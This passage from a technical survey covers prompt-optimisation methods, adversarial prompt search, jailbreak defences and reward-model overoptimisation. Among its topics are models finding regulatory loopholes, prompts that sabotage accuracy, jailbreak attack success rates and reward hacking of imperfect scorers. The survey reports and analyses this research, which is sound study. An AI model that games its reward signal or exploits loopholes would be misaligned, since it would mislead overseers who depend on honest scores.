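GEPA can also search for solutions to a fixed set of problems, using the problems themselves as the training set. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote low-level programs for an AMD chip, and each program was scored by how fully it used the chip's vector hardware. The average score was 4.3 percent when the model could revise its code up to ten times, 16.3 percent when it could also consult technical manuals, and 30.5 percent with GEPA. A single reusable prompt from the same search reached 26.9 percent. GEPA's feedback included passages from the manuals, so 16.3 percent is the fairer baseline.

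### Simpler searches and stronger proposers

GEPA's results don't show which parts of the method are needed. Chen tested this with a stripped-down search similar to APE. It gives the proposer randomly chosen examples, but no transcripts or earlier prompts. It then scores each new prompt on a fixed validation sample and replaces the current prompt only if the score improves.

On GEPA's six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, this search matched GEPA's average accuracy. It used 1,761 rollouts per task instead of 3,936 and cost an average of $7.70 instead of $11.34. GEPA scored six points higher on HotpotQA and led on LiveBench-Math, while the simple search led on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. The search did poorly on HoVer with a small budget, so the reported run used 7,068 rollouts, about as many as GEPA. The comparison covers only one random seed. As in the original experiments, the scores came from known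 answers and automatic checks on every task except PUPA.

The absolute scores in the two papers are not comparable. Qwen3 8B with its original prompt scored 27.3 percent on AIME in the GEPA paper and 47.3 percent in Chen's. That 20-point difference is larger than the gain from either GEPA or GRPO in the original experiment, so the test set-up affected the scores more than the choice of optimiser did.

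*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) kept the feedback but removed the population of candidates. A teacher model reads the results of rollouts and repeatedly revises a single prompt. This method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games, presumably scored by the outcome of play, it was broadly competitive with GEPA, but GRPO did better on some tasks. Chang and Chen conclude that a stronger teacher can partly replace elaborate search. Keeping alternatives helps when a weak proposer makes many poor revisions, but a strong one may identify the problem at the first attempt.

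*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) lets a language model run the whole search. The agent tests ideas with little compute before running a full validation, returns to earlier prompts when a change fails, and accounts for random variation when choosing the final prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the proposer for both methods and the same number of calls to the answering model, it was more accurate than GEPA on separate test sets for every task tested. *SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) optimises the proposer's own prompt as well as the prompts it writes.

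Better feedback can also improve GEPA. *AdaGEPA* (2026) chooses the type of feedback during the search instead of fixing it in advance. On a task that involves extracting users' requests from dialogues, it used half as many rollouts as GEPA and scored 7.7 points higher on new dialogues about familiar services and 5.2 points higher on dialogues about unfamiliar services. The score counts a turn as correct only if every detail of the extracted request matches the human-checked labels.

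### When training the weights does better

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared GRPO-style training with search on a different kind of task. A Qwen model proposed strategies for profiting under simulated regulations, and Gemini 3 Flash simulated the consequences and supplied the score. In 32 of the simulations, the researchers restored loopholes that regulators had since closed. They counted how many of these each method rediscovered, using a further language-model judgement that agreed with human labels in 93 of 100 test cases.

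| Same rollout budget | Known loopholes found | Strategies that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Repeated prompting with a list of closed loopholes | 42.8% | 79.3% |
| EvoPrompt, which combines and mutates prompts | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% |

Training scored highest, but only modestly above best-of-n, which received no feedback between samples. In the paper's social-media engagement example, training scored 25 times as high as repeated prompting. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns against treating this single case as a general measure of the difference between the methods.

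The experiment by Liu and colleagues did not include GEPA, which suits their task less well. GEPA searches for one instruction that corrects a mistake common to many inputs. Liu and colleagues kept needing new strategies for each set of rules, because each loophole was closed once the model found it. A written lesson from one success is therefore less useful in their setting.

Wahi suggests comparing such results by the behaviour each method can produce, how efficiently it searches, and how informative its feedback is. In GEPA's strongest cases, the base model could already do the task but lacked an explanation of it, and the transcripts showed what was missing. A prompt helps less when the model lacks the skill, which may be why GRPO did better on AIME, though one 30-problem exam is thin evidence. The rollout budget also matters. A method that reads transcripts can improve after a few dozen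 rollouts. Training needs many more, but it can change behaviour that is hard to put into words.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation via Prompt Optimization* combines the two approaches by alternating between them, using feedback from the environment to improve both the prompts and the weights.

### Side effects of an optimised prompt

Best-of-n cannot make a response more than n times as likely as under the base model, but a new prompt has no such limit. Wahi points out that restricting a prompt's length doesn't usefully restrict the KL divergence, since one line can change behaviour greatly and a long addition may change little. Agrawal and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by running GEPA in reverse, to find a prompt that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task. A few irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME, measured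 against known answers, from 76 to 10 percent. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer.

A better average score can come with less varied responses. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) applied GEPA to Qwen3-8B in a board-game setting, using game results as the score. The model's rating improved modestly, but in 200 games against one opponent the number of distinct games fell from 96 to 6. A prompt that improves single responses could therefore give best-of-n less varied candidates to choose from.

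Prompts can also carry over from one model to another. The prompts that GEPA found for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, more than TextGrad or MIPROv2 achieved when optimising for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Chang and Chen found that transfer worked best within a family of models. Moving prompts to a weaker model is riskier. In *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues report that the instruction-heavy prompts strong models write can overwhelm small ones and make their responses worse.

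### Training a model to write prompts

The proposer can also be trained on the scores. RLPrompt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a generator of prompt tokens, with the answering model's performance as the reward. Later systems such as PRewrite, PRL and Prompt-MII trained language models to write instructions from task descriptions or labelled examples.

Chen measured how much training the prompt writer adds in StablePrompt, which updates the writer with a version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Chen froze the writer and kept everything else, including the random examples it received and the selection of the best prompts. The scores came from the benchmarks' known answers.

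On two groups of classification tasks, the frozen writer did as well as the trained one at about a third of the cost. Training added 1.8 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 2.3 points on a set of text-generation tasks. It added 4.4 points on tasks that require inferring an instruction from examples, but the frozen writer caught up when run for 100 passes over the data instead of 30. Each version's score is the best test score among its top five prompts, which inflates the absolute scores but treats the two versions equally.

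Singhal and colleagues argue that earlier prompt writers worked blind, because they never saw how the answering model behaved. Their method, RLPE (October 2026), trains an "advisor" model with nine billion parameters, Qwen-3.5-9B, to write prompts for gpt-oss-20b. Each training step works as follows:

1. Show the advisor ten questions, the answering model's responses to them under a basic prompt, and whether each response was correct.
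2. Have the advisor write eight new prompts for the same set of ten.
3. Run the answering model on the ten questions with each prompt. The reward is the share it gets right, or −0.1 if the prompt has the wrong format.
4. Use GRPO to make the advisor more likely to write prompts that beat the average of their group.

Each step does this for 32 sets of questions. Over 50 steps, the advisor writes 12,800 prompts, which takes about 128,000 answers if the model attempts each question once. That is over 30 times GEPA's average budget in its original tests. After training, a new prompt requires only ten scored responses and one call to the advisor, which is not used to answer questions. The researchers removed training questions that the model answered equally well under good and bad prompts, since the advisor can't learn from them.

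Separate advisors were trained on Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multi-step reasoning) and PlanBench (planning how to stack blocks). JustLogic, a test of deductive reasoning, was not used in training. Programs checked all the answers. The table gives gpt-oss-20b's accuracy in percent with prompts from each source.

| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench | JustLogic |
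|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, trained with RLPE | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0 to 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| TextGrad | below 51.6 | below 27.5 | 51.5 | 58.4 |
| GEPA | below 51.6 | below 27.5 | 50.8 | 65.5 |

The trained advisor wrote the best prompts on two benchmarks, even though TextGrad and GEPA used GPT-5.6 Sol as their proposer and could choose their final prompt on the full validation set. The advisor's scores are averages over ten prompts, without selection. But the advisor had been trained on thousands of prompts for the same benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had not. On JustLogic, where the advisor lacked that advantage, GEPA beat the best advisor by 11 points.

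The choice of benchmarks also favours prompting. The researchers picked tests on which gpt-oss-20b improves greatly when it reasons for longer, then ran it at its lowest reasoning setting. One of the advisor's prompts forbids guessing and requires the model to write out and check every step. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer reasoning, which a higher setting would also produce.

The advisor learned to revise prompts without being trained to. When given the untrained model's prompts for Enigmata and new examples of their failures, it improved accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 for Claude Opus 5. Revising its own prompts added less than 3 points on any benchmark.

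Its skill depended partly on the model it had trained with. On Enigmata, its prompts raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family, by 12.3 points on average. GPT-5 nano gained only 1.2 points, while GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B lost between 1.7 and 3.4 points. The best of ten prompts added 8.5 points for GPT-5 nano, but the researchers chose it by its test score, so that figure overstates the gain a user could expect.

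## Reusing adversarial search to improve responses

Prompts written by a language model are usually readable. Research on adversarial attacks offers another way to find prompts, and the results often look like nonsense. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a model fail. If L measures the error in the model's output f for an input x with correct output y, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that maximises

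L(f(x + δ), y).

An adversarial search can also find the change that helps most if it minimises the quantity it would otherwise maximise. It can still use the model's derivatives to decide what to change, and the model's weights stay fixed.

### Unadversarial examples in computer vision

In 2020, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Unadversarial Examples*, applied this reversal to image recognition. They considered cases where a designer controls the objects a camera will see, such as a landing pad for drones. One of their methods makes a printable patch for each class of object:

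1. Start with a random pattern for one class, such as tigers.
2. Paste it onto a training image of a tiger at a random position, angle and size.
3. Compute how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel of the patch.
4. Shift the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat with another image.

A patch covering 5 percent of the image raised the accuracy of a standard classifier on ImageNet, a large photo collection, by 26.3 percent. On images degraded by fog, blur, noise and other corruptions, accuracy rose by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although the patches had not been optimised for any of these conditions. The researchers also printed some patches and taped them to household objects. The classifier then recognised a toy racing car in 83 percent of photographs, up from 22 percent, and a coffee pot in 56 percent, up from 39 percent.

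A patch that makes a classifier output "tiger" helps only if whoever attaches it already knows the object is a tiger. A prompt has to help with questions whose answers the user doesn't know, so prompt searches look for one piece of text that improves the responses to many different inputs.

### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt

A pixel can change by a small amount, but a character or token can only be replaced by another one. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses derivatives to estimate how much each replacement would change the loss. It represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. The estimated change from replacing a with b is the derivative of the loss for b's entry at that position minus the derivative for a's entry. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the estimates for every possible replacement, while testing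 each one in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 13,800 forward passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one article changed its label from "World" with 57 percent confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95 percent. A beam search over several changes made the classifier choose the wrong topic with at least 90 percent confidence on more than 90 percent of articles.

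Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, adapted the idea to make correct answers more likely. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to fill in blanks. To classify a film review, the program gives the model the review, a few "trigger" tokens and a blank. It then compares the probabilities of positive and negative words in the blank. The trigger tokens are the same for every review, and the search improves them one at a time:

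1. On a batch of labelled examples, compute the gradient g of the correct label's log-probability with respect to the trigger token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.
2. Use g to estimate the effect of every possible replacement, and shortlist the k most promising tokens.
3. Test each shortlisted token exactly on another batch, and keep the best.
4. Repeat, and finally return the prompt that did best on separate development data.

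If the current token has embedding e_old and a candidate w has embedding e_w, the estimated gain is (e_w − e_old) · g. The term e_old · g is the same for every candidate, so the program only has to rank candidates by e_w · g. The exact test is necessary because the estimate assumes that the log-probability changes linearly between the two embeddings. With k = 100 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the program runs 100 exact tests per step instead of 50,000.

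The table shows accuracy in percent. SST-2 is a set of film reviews, and LAMA tests factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Obama was born in ___."

| | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 63.2 | 82.3 | 93.5 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 85.2 | 91.4 | 96.7 |
| LAMA, BERT | 31.1 | 43.3 | not tested |

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues had already raised the LAMA score to 39.6 percent by collecting and paraphrasing prompts and combining the answers they produced. AutoPrompt scored higher with a single prompt per type of fact. These results mattered at the time because they showed that the models contained more factual knowledge than hand-written prompts had revealed.

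In a further experiment, BERT read a sentence stating a fact and had to extract part of it. Its accuracy was 90.7 percent, but fell to 56.4 percent when the experimenters replaced the fact with a false one, so many of the earlier answers had come from stored knowledge rather than the sentence. When the training data was unbalanced, AutoPrompt's prompts often just made the most common label more likely. They also did little better than chance on two tests of paraphrase and entailment.

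### Using a reward model's score

AutoPrompt is given the correct label in advance, and the probability of that label changes smoothly with the prompt's embeddings. A reward model scores a response that the base model has yet to write. Sampling the tokens of that response blocks the gradient, because a tiny change to the prompt's embeddings usually leaves the sampled text unchanged and occasionally replaces one token with another. There are three main ways around this.

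A relaxation replaces each random draw with a weighted blend of tokens. The usual formula is the Gumbel-softmax, which *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) gives as

weight of token i = exp((uᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((uⱼ + gⱼ)/τ),

where uᵢ is the token's logit, gᵢ is random noise and τ is a temperature. If two tokens have noisy logits of 1.0 and 0.5, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38 at τ = 1, and 0.993 and 0.007 at τ = 0.1. Derivatives can now pass from the reward model back through the blend to the prompt. But the reward model learned from real text, so its scores for blends may be unreliable. It must also be differentiable and accept the base model's vocabulary.

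A policy-gradient estimate keeps the real text and needs only its score. For a prompt c and input x,

gradient of expected reward = E[r(x, y) × gradient of log p(y | c, x)],

where the average runs over sampled responses y. Subtracting the average score makes the estimate less noisy. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, their weights become 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the search favours prompts that make the best response more likely and the worst one less likely. *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* (2025) uses the Gumbel-softmax to guide diffusion models, and recommends a policy-gradient estimate when the reward isn't differentiable.

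Black-box search, which includes methods where a language model proposes candidates, doesn't use derivatives. Unlike AutoPrompt, it doesn't need access to the model's internals. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes how the field moved from adjusting embeddings to searching directly in natural language.

There is very little direct evidence on gradient-guided token replacement against a reward model trained on human preferences. AutoPrompt used known labels instead of a reward model. GReaTer, a later method described in *GREATERPROMPT* (2025), computes gradients through the model's generated reasoning, but its loss also comes from known answers.

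The closest experiment is in *RLPrompt* by Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022). They trained a small network by reinforcement learning to write five-token prompts that made GPT-2 rewrite restaurant reviews with the opposite sentiment. The reward combined two learned scores, one for preserving the content and one for the new style. Because some reviews are easier to rewrite than others, they standardised the scores for each review before comparing prompts. Without this step, training easily collapsed.

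With the largest GPT-2, the learned prompts scored 61.4 on a combined measure of content, style and fluency, compared with 53.4 for hand-written prompts. The automatic measures resemble the reward, so the human ratings are better evidence. People rated the learned prompts 4.63 overall on a five-point scale, the hand-written ones 4.49 and a fine-tuned model 4.72. Every prompt also used best-of-32 selection with the same reward, so the experiment shows that prompt search can add to best-of-n, but the gain in human ratings was small.

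Deng and colleagues also compared their method, RLPrompt, with AutoPrompt on seven classification tasks, using 16 labelled examples per class. Average accuracy was 75.8 percent for RLPrompt, 68.6 for hand-written prompts and 56.7 for AutoPrompt, which suggests that gradient-guided replacement is unreliable with so little data.

### Adversarial in-context learning

In adversarial in-context learning, "adversarial" refers to a contest between two models. Do, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Optimization via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, borrowed the design from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Here both players are language models with fixed weights, and the search changes only their prompts. A generator answers questions, and a discriminator estimates the probability D that an answer is a real one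 from the dataset. The objective is

J = average of log D(real answer) + average of log(1 − D(generated answer)).

The discriminator's prompt should make J high and the generator's should make it low. If D is 0.8 for real answers and 0.3 for generated ones, J is −0.58. If a better generator prompt raises D for generated answers to 0.6, J falls to −1.14.

In each round, a third language model writes five variants of every instruction and worked example in the discriminator's prompt. The program keeps a variant if it raises J, then repeats the process for the generator's prompt, keeping variants that lower J. The main experiments used three rounds and 20 labelled examples.

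The method beat the other prompt searches on all 11 tasks in the main comparison, with each of three base models. ChatGPT's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 79.4 to 82.3 percent. On news summaries, overlap with the references rose from 25.2 to 28.2, while choosing prompts directly by that overlap on a small labelled sample gave 25.1. A learned score can therefore guide the search better than the final measure computed on a small sample. However, these models are now old, and the discriminator rewards resemblance to the reference answers, so it would penalise an answer that was noticeably better than them.

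### Prompts that make a model safer

Researchers have also used adversarial search to find text that makes safety-trained models answer harmful requests. To find protective prompts, they reverse the objective and search for added text that keeps the model refusing. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022) describes an early version for text classifiers that tunes an extra prefix of embeddings for each batch of inputs.

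Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, search for a 20-token suffix that works against the strongest of several attacks. Every 50 steps, the program picks the attack that makes a harmful answer most likely with the current suffix in place. It then replaces suffix tokens by AutoPrompt's method of shortlisting and exact testing, so as to minimise

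−log p(refusal | attacked request, suffix).

The paper's theory describes good behaviour as a high score from a reward model, but its search raises the probability of a fixed refusal, which avoids the problem of optimizing a score on sampled text.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, alternate between improving an attack and improving a 15-token protective prefix. Their objective also includes ordinary questions:

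α × loss on helpful answers + (1 − α) × loss on refusals.

The table shows two measures before and after adding the protective text: attack success, averaged over several attacks, and scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of ordinary conversation.

| | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Robust suffix, Vicuna-13B | 48.0% → 29.6% | 6.57 → 5.96 |
| Robust suffix, Llama-2-7B | 9.7% → 3.2% | 6.18 → 6.05 |
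| Robust suffix, GPT-3.5 | 27.2% → 18.5% | 8.32 → 7.81 |
| Robust suffix, GPT-4 | 19.2% → 15.7% | 9.32 → 9.20 |
| Tuned prefix, Vicuna-7B | 70.8% → 1.8% | 6.55 → 6.68 |
| Tuned prefix, Llama-2-7B | 32.6% → 0.8% | 6.75 → 6.78 |

The two methods' success rates are not comparable because they faced different attacks and harmful requests. The suffix's test was harder in one respect, because four of the six attacks and some of the kinds of harm were not used in its search. On a benchmark with the attacks used in the search, the suffix cut the strongest attack's success rate against GPT-4 from 50 to 6 percent. The suffix lowered every model's MT-Bench score, while the prefix slightly raised the scores of both its models. The term for helpful answers is a likely reason for this difference, although neither paper tested its effect on the other's method.

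Zhou and colleagues also let attackers optimise against the finished suffix, but the strongest attack's success rate on Vicuna rose only from 16 to 20 percent. Mo and colleagues designed their prefix for attackers who cannot see the defence. They consider protection against fully informed attackers an ideal rather than a practical goal.

### Why optimised prompts are often unreadable

AutoPrompt's best prompt for RoBERTa on film reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Its objective doesn't reward grammar, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts, very few of which are sensible phrases. Requiring readability can lower performance. When Deng and colleagues restricted their search to more fluent prompts, the score for preserving content fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

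Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied such prompts across a wide range of open models. For each ordinary prompt, they used a gradient-guided search to find a different string that made the model produce similar continuations, as measured by KL divergence. They then removed one token at a time to see how much the model's behaviour changed.

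A few tokens accounted for most of an optimised prompt's effect. In one prompt of 19 words and a full stop, removing the full stop changed the divergence by 16.2, while removing the next most important token, "Bee", changed it by 2.8. Punctuation and nouns mattered most, as in ordinary prompts, but optimised prompts used more tokens that were rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the model has learned less about these tokens, which may give them a stronger effect during the search, but they didn't test this directly.

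The models represent optimised and ordinary prompts differently. A simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy from a small number of internal activations, but did little better than chance at separating two sets of ordinary prompts. The researchers expected optimised prompts to depend more on the distinguishing activations, but setting them to zero usually affected both kinds of prompt to a similar degree. The model can therefore produce similar outputs from recognisably different internal states, and the activations that identify an optimised prompt don't fully explain how it works.

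### Transfer between models

An unreadable prompt can still work on a model other than the one used to find it. Deng and colleagues searched for two-token sentiment classification prompts on one model and tried them on others. Prompts found on RoBERTa-base were 88.2 percent accurate on that model and 89.9 percent accurate on RoBERTa-large. The accuracy of prompts found on RoBERTa-large fell from 90.7 percent on that model to 76.8 percent on a small, distilled version. Prompts generally transferred better to larger models than to smaller ones, so searching on a smaller model can sometimes replace searching on a larger one.

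Gradient-guided search can also help models whose internals are private, because a prompt found on one model can work on another. Zhou and colleagues found their protective suffix on Llama-2-7B and used it unchanged on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It helped both, but it lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4 by 44 percentage points for the strongest familiar attack and by only 3.5 on the broader benchmark. A prompt's success on one model and one set of inputs is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work elsewhere.

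## Why harder search can lower true quality

Suppose a base model gives three kinds of response to a prompt. Ordinary responses make up 90 percent of its output and have a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 0.5. Another 9 percent are good, with a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 1. The last 1 percent exploit a flaw in the reward model, so they have a proxy score of 2 but a true reward of 0.

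Best-of-n returns an ordinary response only if all n draws are ordinary, which happens with probability 0.9ⁿ. It returns an exploit if at least one turns up, with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and a good response in the remaining cases. The average true reward is therefore

0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 1 × (0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ) = 0.99ⁿ − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ.

| n | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
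|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 18.5% | 66.6% | 14.9% | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.1% | 52.4% | 47.4% | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 92.4% | 1.92 | 0.08 |

True reward peaks at n = 17. Up to that point, the gain from replacing ordinary responses with good ones outweighs the loss from replacing good ones with exploits. Beyond it, few ordinary responses are left to replace, so the loss outweighs the gain. The proxy score keeps rising as true reward falls, so someone tracking only the proxy would miss this overoptimisation.

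The reward model in this example would do well in a normal accuracy test. Given two random responses that differ in true quality, it scores the better one higher 89 percent of the time. It badly overrates only one response in a hundred, but best-of-256 returns one of those overrated responses 92 percent of the time.

### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Tracing such a curve with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then ran best-of-n against each proxy and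 recorded the proxy and gold scores.

The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and R is the gain in gold score, the curves fit the formula

R = d(α − βd).

α is the early gain per unit of d, and β is the rate at which the gain erodes. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). It then predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), which makes the formula more convincing than if they had fitted it to all the data afterwards.

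The slope of R is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak gain is 1, at a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 147. The gain is still 0.66 at n = 60,000 and reaches zero only after about 24 million draws. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. It is much faster in the example with three kinds of response, where every exploit has the same frequency. An average over many prompts combines declines that start at different values of n.

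Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and β changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak for a given size. More training data also helped, although the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. A six-billion-parameter base model gained less from the search than the smaller one because its responses started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

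Results for individual questions were much less regular than the averages. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten draws, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 draws, it returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At 30,000 draws, it returned an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, but not any further gap between the larger one and human judgement.

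Gao and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning against the same proxies. The gold score again rose and fell, but it followed a different formula:

R = d(α − β log d).

This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. Training required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and its gold score also fell more slowly per nat after the peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although training reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty during training did not raise the gold score at a given divergence and had the same effect as stopping earlier. The researchers caution that this finding may depend on the training settings.

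### Noise and systematic errors

These results are an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the ways this can happen into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. Gao and colleagues used this division to ask which effects could make true quality decline.

A regressional effect comes from random noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. If the search returns a response whose score is s above average, its true reward is above average by

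s × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

on average. With equal variances, half of the winner's lead is luck. The table shows the result for best-of-n when both standard deviations are 1.

| n | Proxy score of the winner | True reward of the winner | True reward with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
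| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The noise removes 29 percent of the possible gain at every n, and the gap between proxy score and true reward widens as n increases. But true reward never falls, so noise of this kind can't explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

An extremal effect occurs when a relationship that held in the training data breaks down beyond it. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. A hard search will then return answers longer than any the reward model was trained on, past the point where length helps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern. Strong optimisation reaches kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

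A causal effect occurs when the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Rewarding length therefore wastes some of the search, as random noise does. An adversarial effect requires a model that deliberately manipulates its scorer, which Gao and colleagues considered the models they tested incapable of doing. However, a prompt search can find manipulative text without any such intent.

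Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline, and hence the β term, to extremal effects. They attribute the difference between the proxy's early slope and α to regressional effects. This interpretation fits their finding that β shrinks as reward models grow, but they did not measure the two effects separately.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The Gaussian calculation assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

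A KL penalty gives little protection when proxy scores have a heavy tail. Suppose a response from the base model scores above t with probability 1/t³, so that one in a million scores above 100. A policy that returns such a response 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average proxy score by about 1.5 points with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. A policy that instead returns responses scoring above 10,000, but only once in 10,000 times, gains the same 1.5 points with a divergence of 0.002 nats. A policy can gain any fixed number of points with a divergence as close to zero as it likes by returning higher-scoring responses more rarely. If the high scores are errors, true reward barely changes, because the policy almost always behaves like the base model.

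This doesn't work with a light tail. If the probability of scoring above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same two policies gain about 1 point each, with KL divergences of 0.94 and 1.00 nats. Using higher scores less often reduces the divergence, but those scores are also rarer to begin with, which cancels the reduction.

These policies were constructed to defeat a KL penalty, and best-of-n doesn't behave like them. Kwa and colleagues' results on accepting only responses that score above a threshold are closer to best-of-n. If the error is independent of true reward and has a heavy tail, and the tail of the true reward is sufficiently lighter, the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because almost every extreme score then comes from an extreme error, which carries no information about quality. If instead the error's tail is lighter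 than any exponential, as a Gaussian's is, and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

Independent errors can therefore erase all the benefit of a search, but they can't push true reward below the base model's average. For true reward to fall below that average, as in the example with 256 draws, the overrated responses must also be worse than typical ones.

Harder search can stop improving true quality even when the proxy's errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which true reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, and for the rest it adds an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all extreme proxy scores go to responses of middling quality, because only those can have large errors. As the threshold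 for selecting responses by proxy score rises, their average true reward levels off at about 1.

To see which kind of tail real reward models have, the researchers tested two open ones, based on models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 strings written by a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama text looked roughly Gaussian. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but a random token generator would not be used as a base model in practice.

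Samples of this size contain little information about one-in-a-million responses, so the researchers also ran a gradient-guided token search for high-scoring text. The text it found was so improbable under the Llama model that returning it 1 percent of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13 nats from that model and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. They conclude that these reward models' scores have light tails, which suggests that the errors in those scores do too.

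Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause the decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happened because errors and quality are linked, and the features that earn undeserved points also make responses worse. They add that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open models, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

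### The shape of the curve

Best-of-n selects by rank, so the shape of the curve depends on how true reward varies with a response's rank under the proxy. Let r(u) be the average true reward of responses at percentile u of the proxy score. The winner's percentile has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the average true reward is

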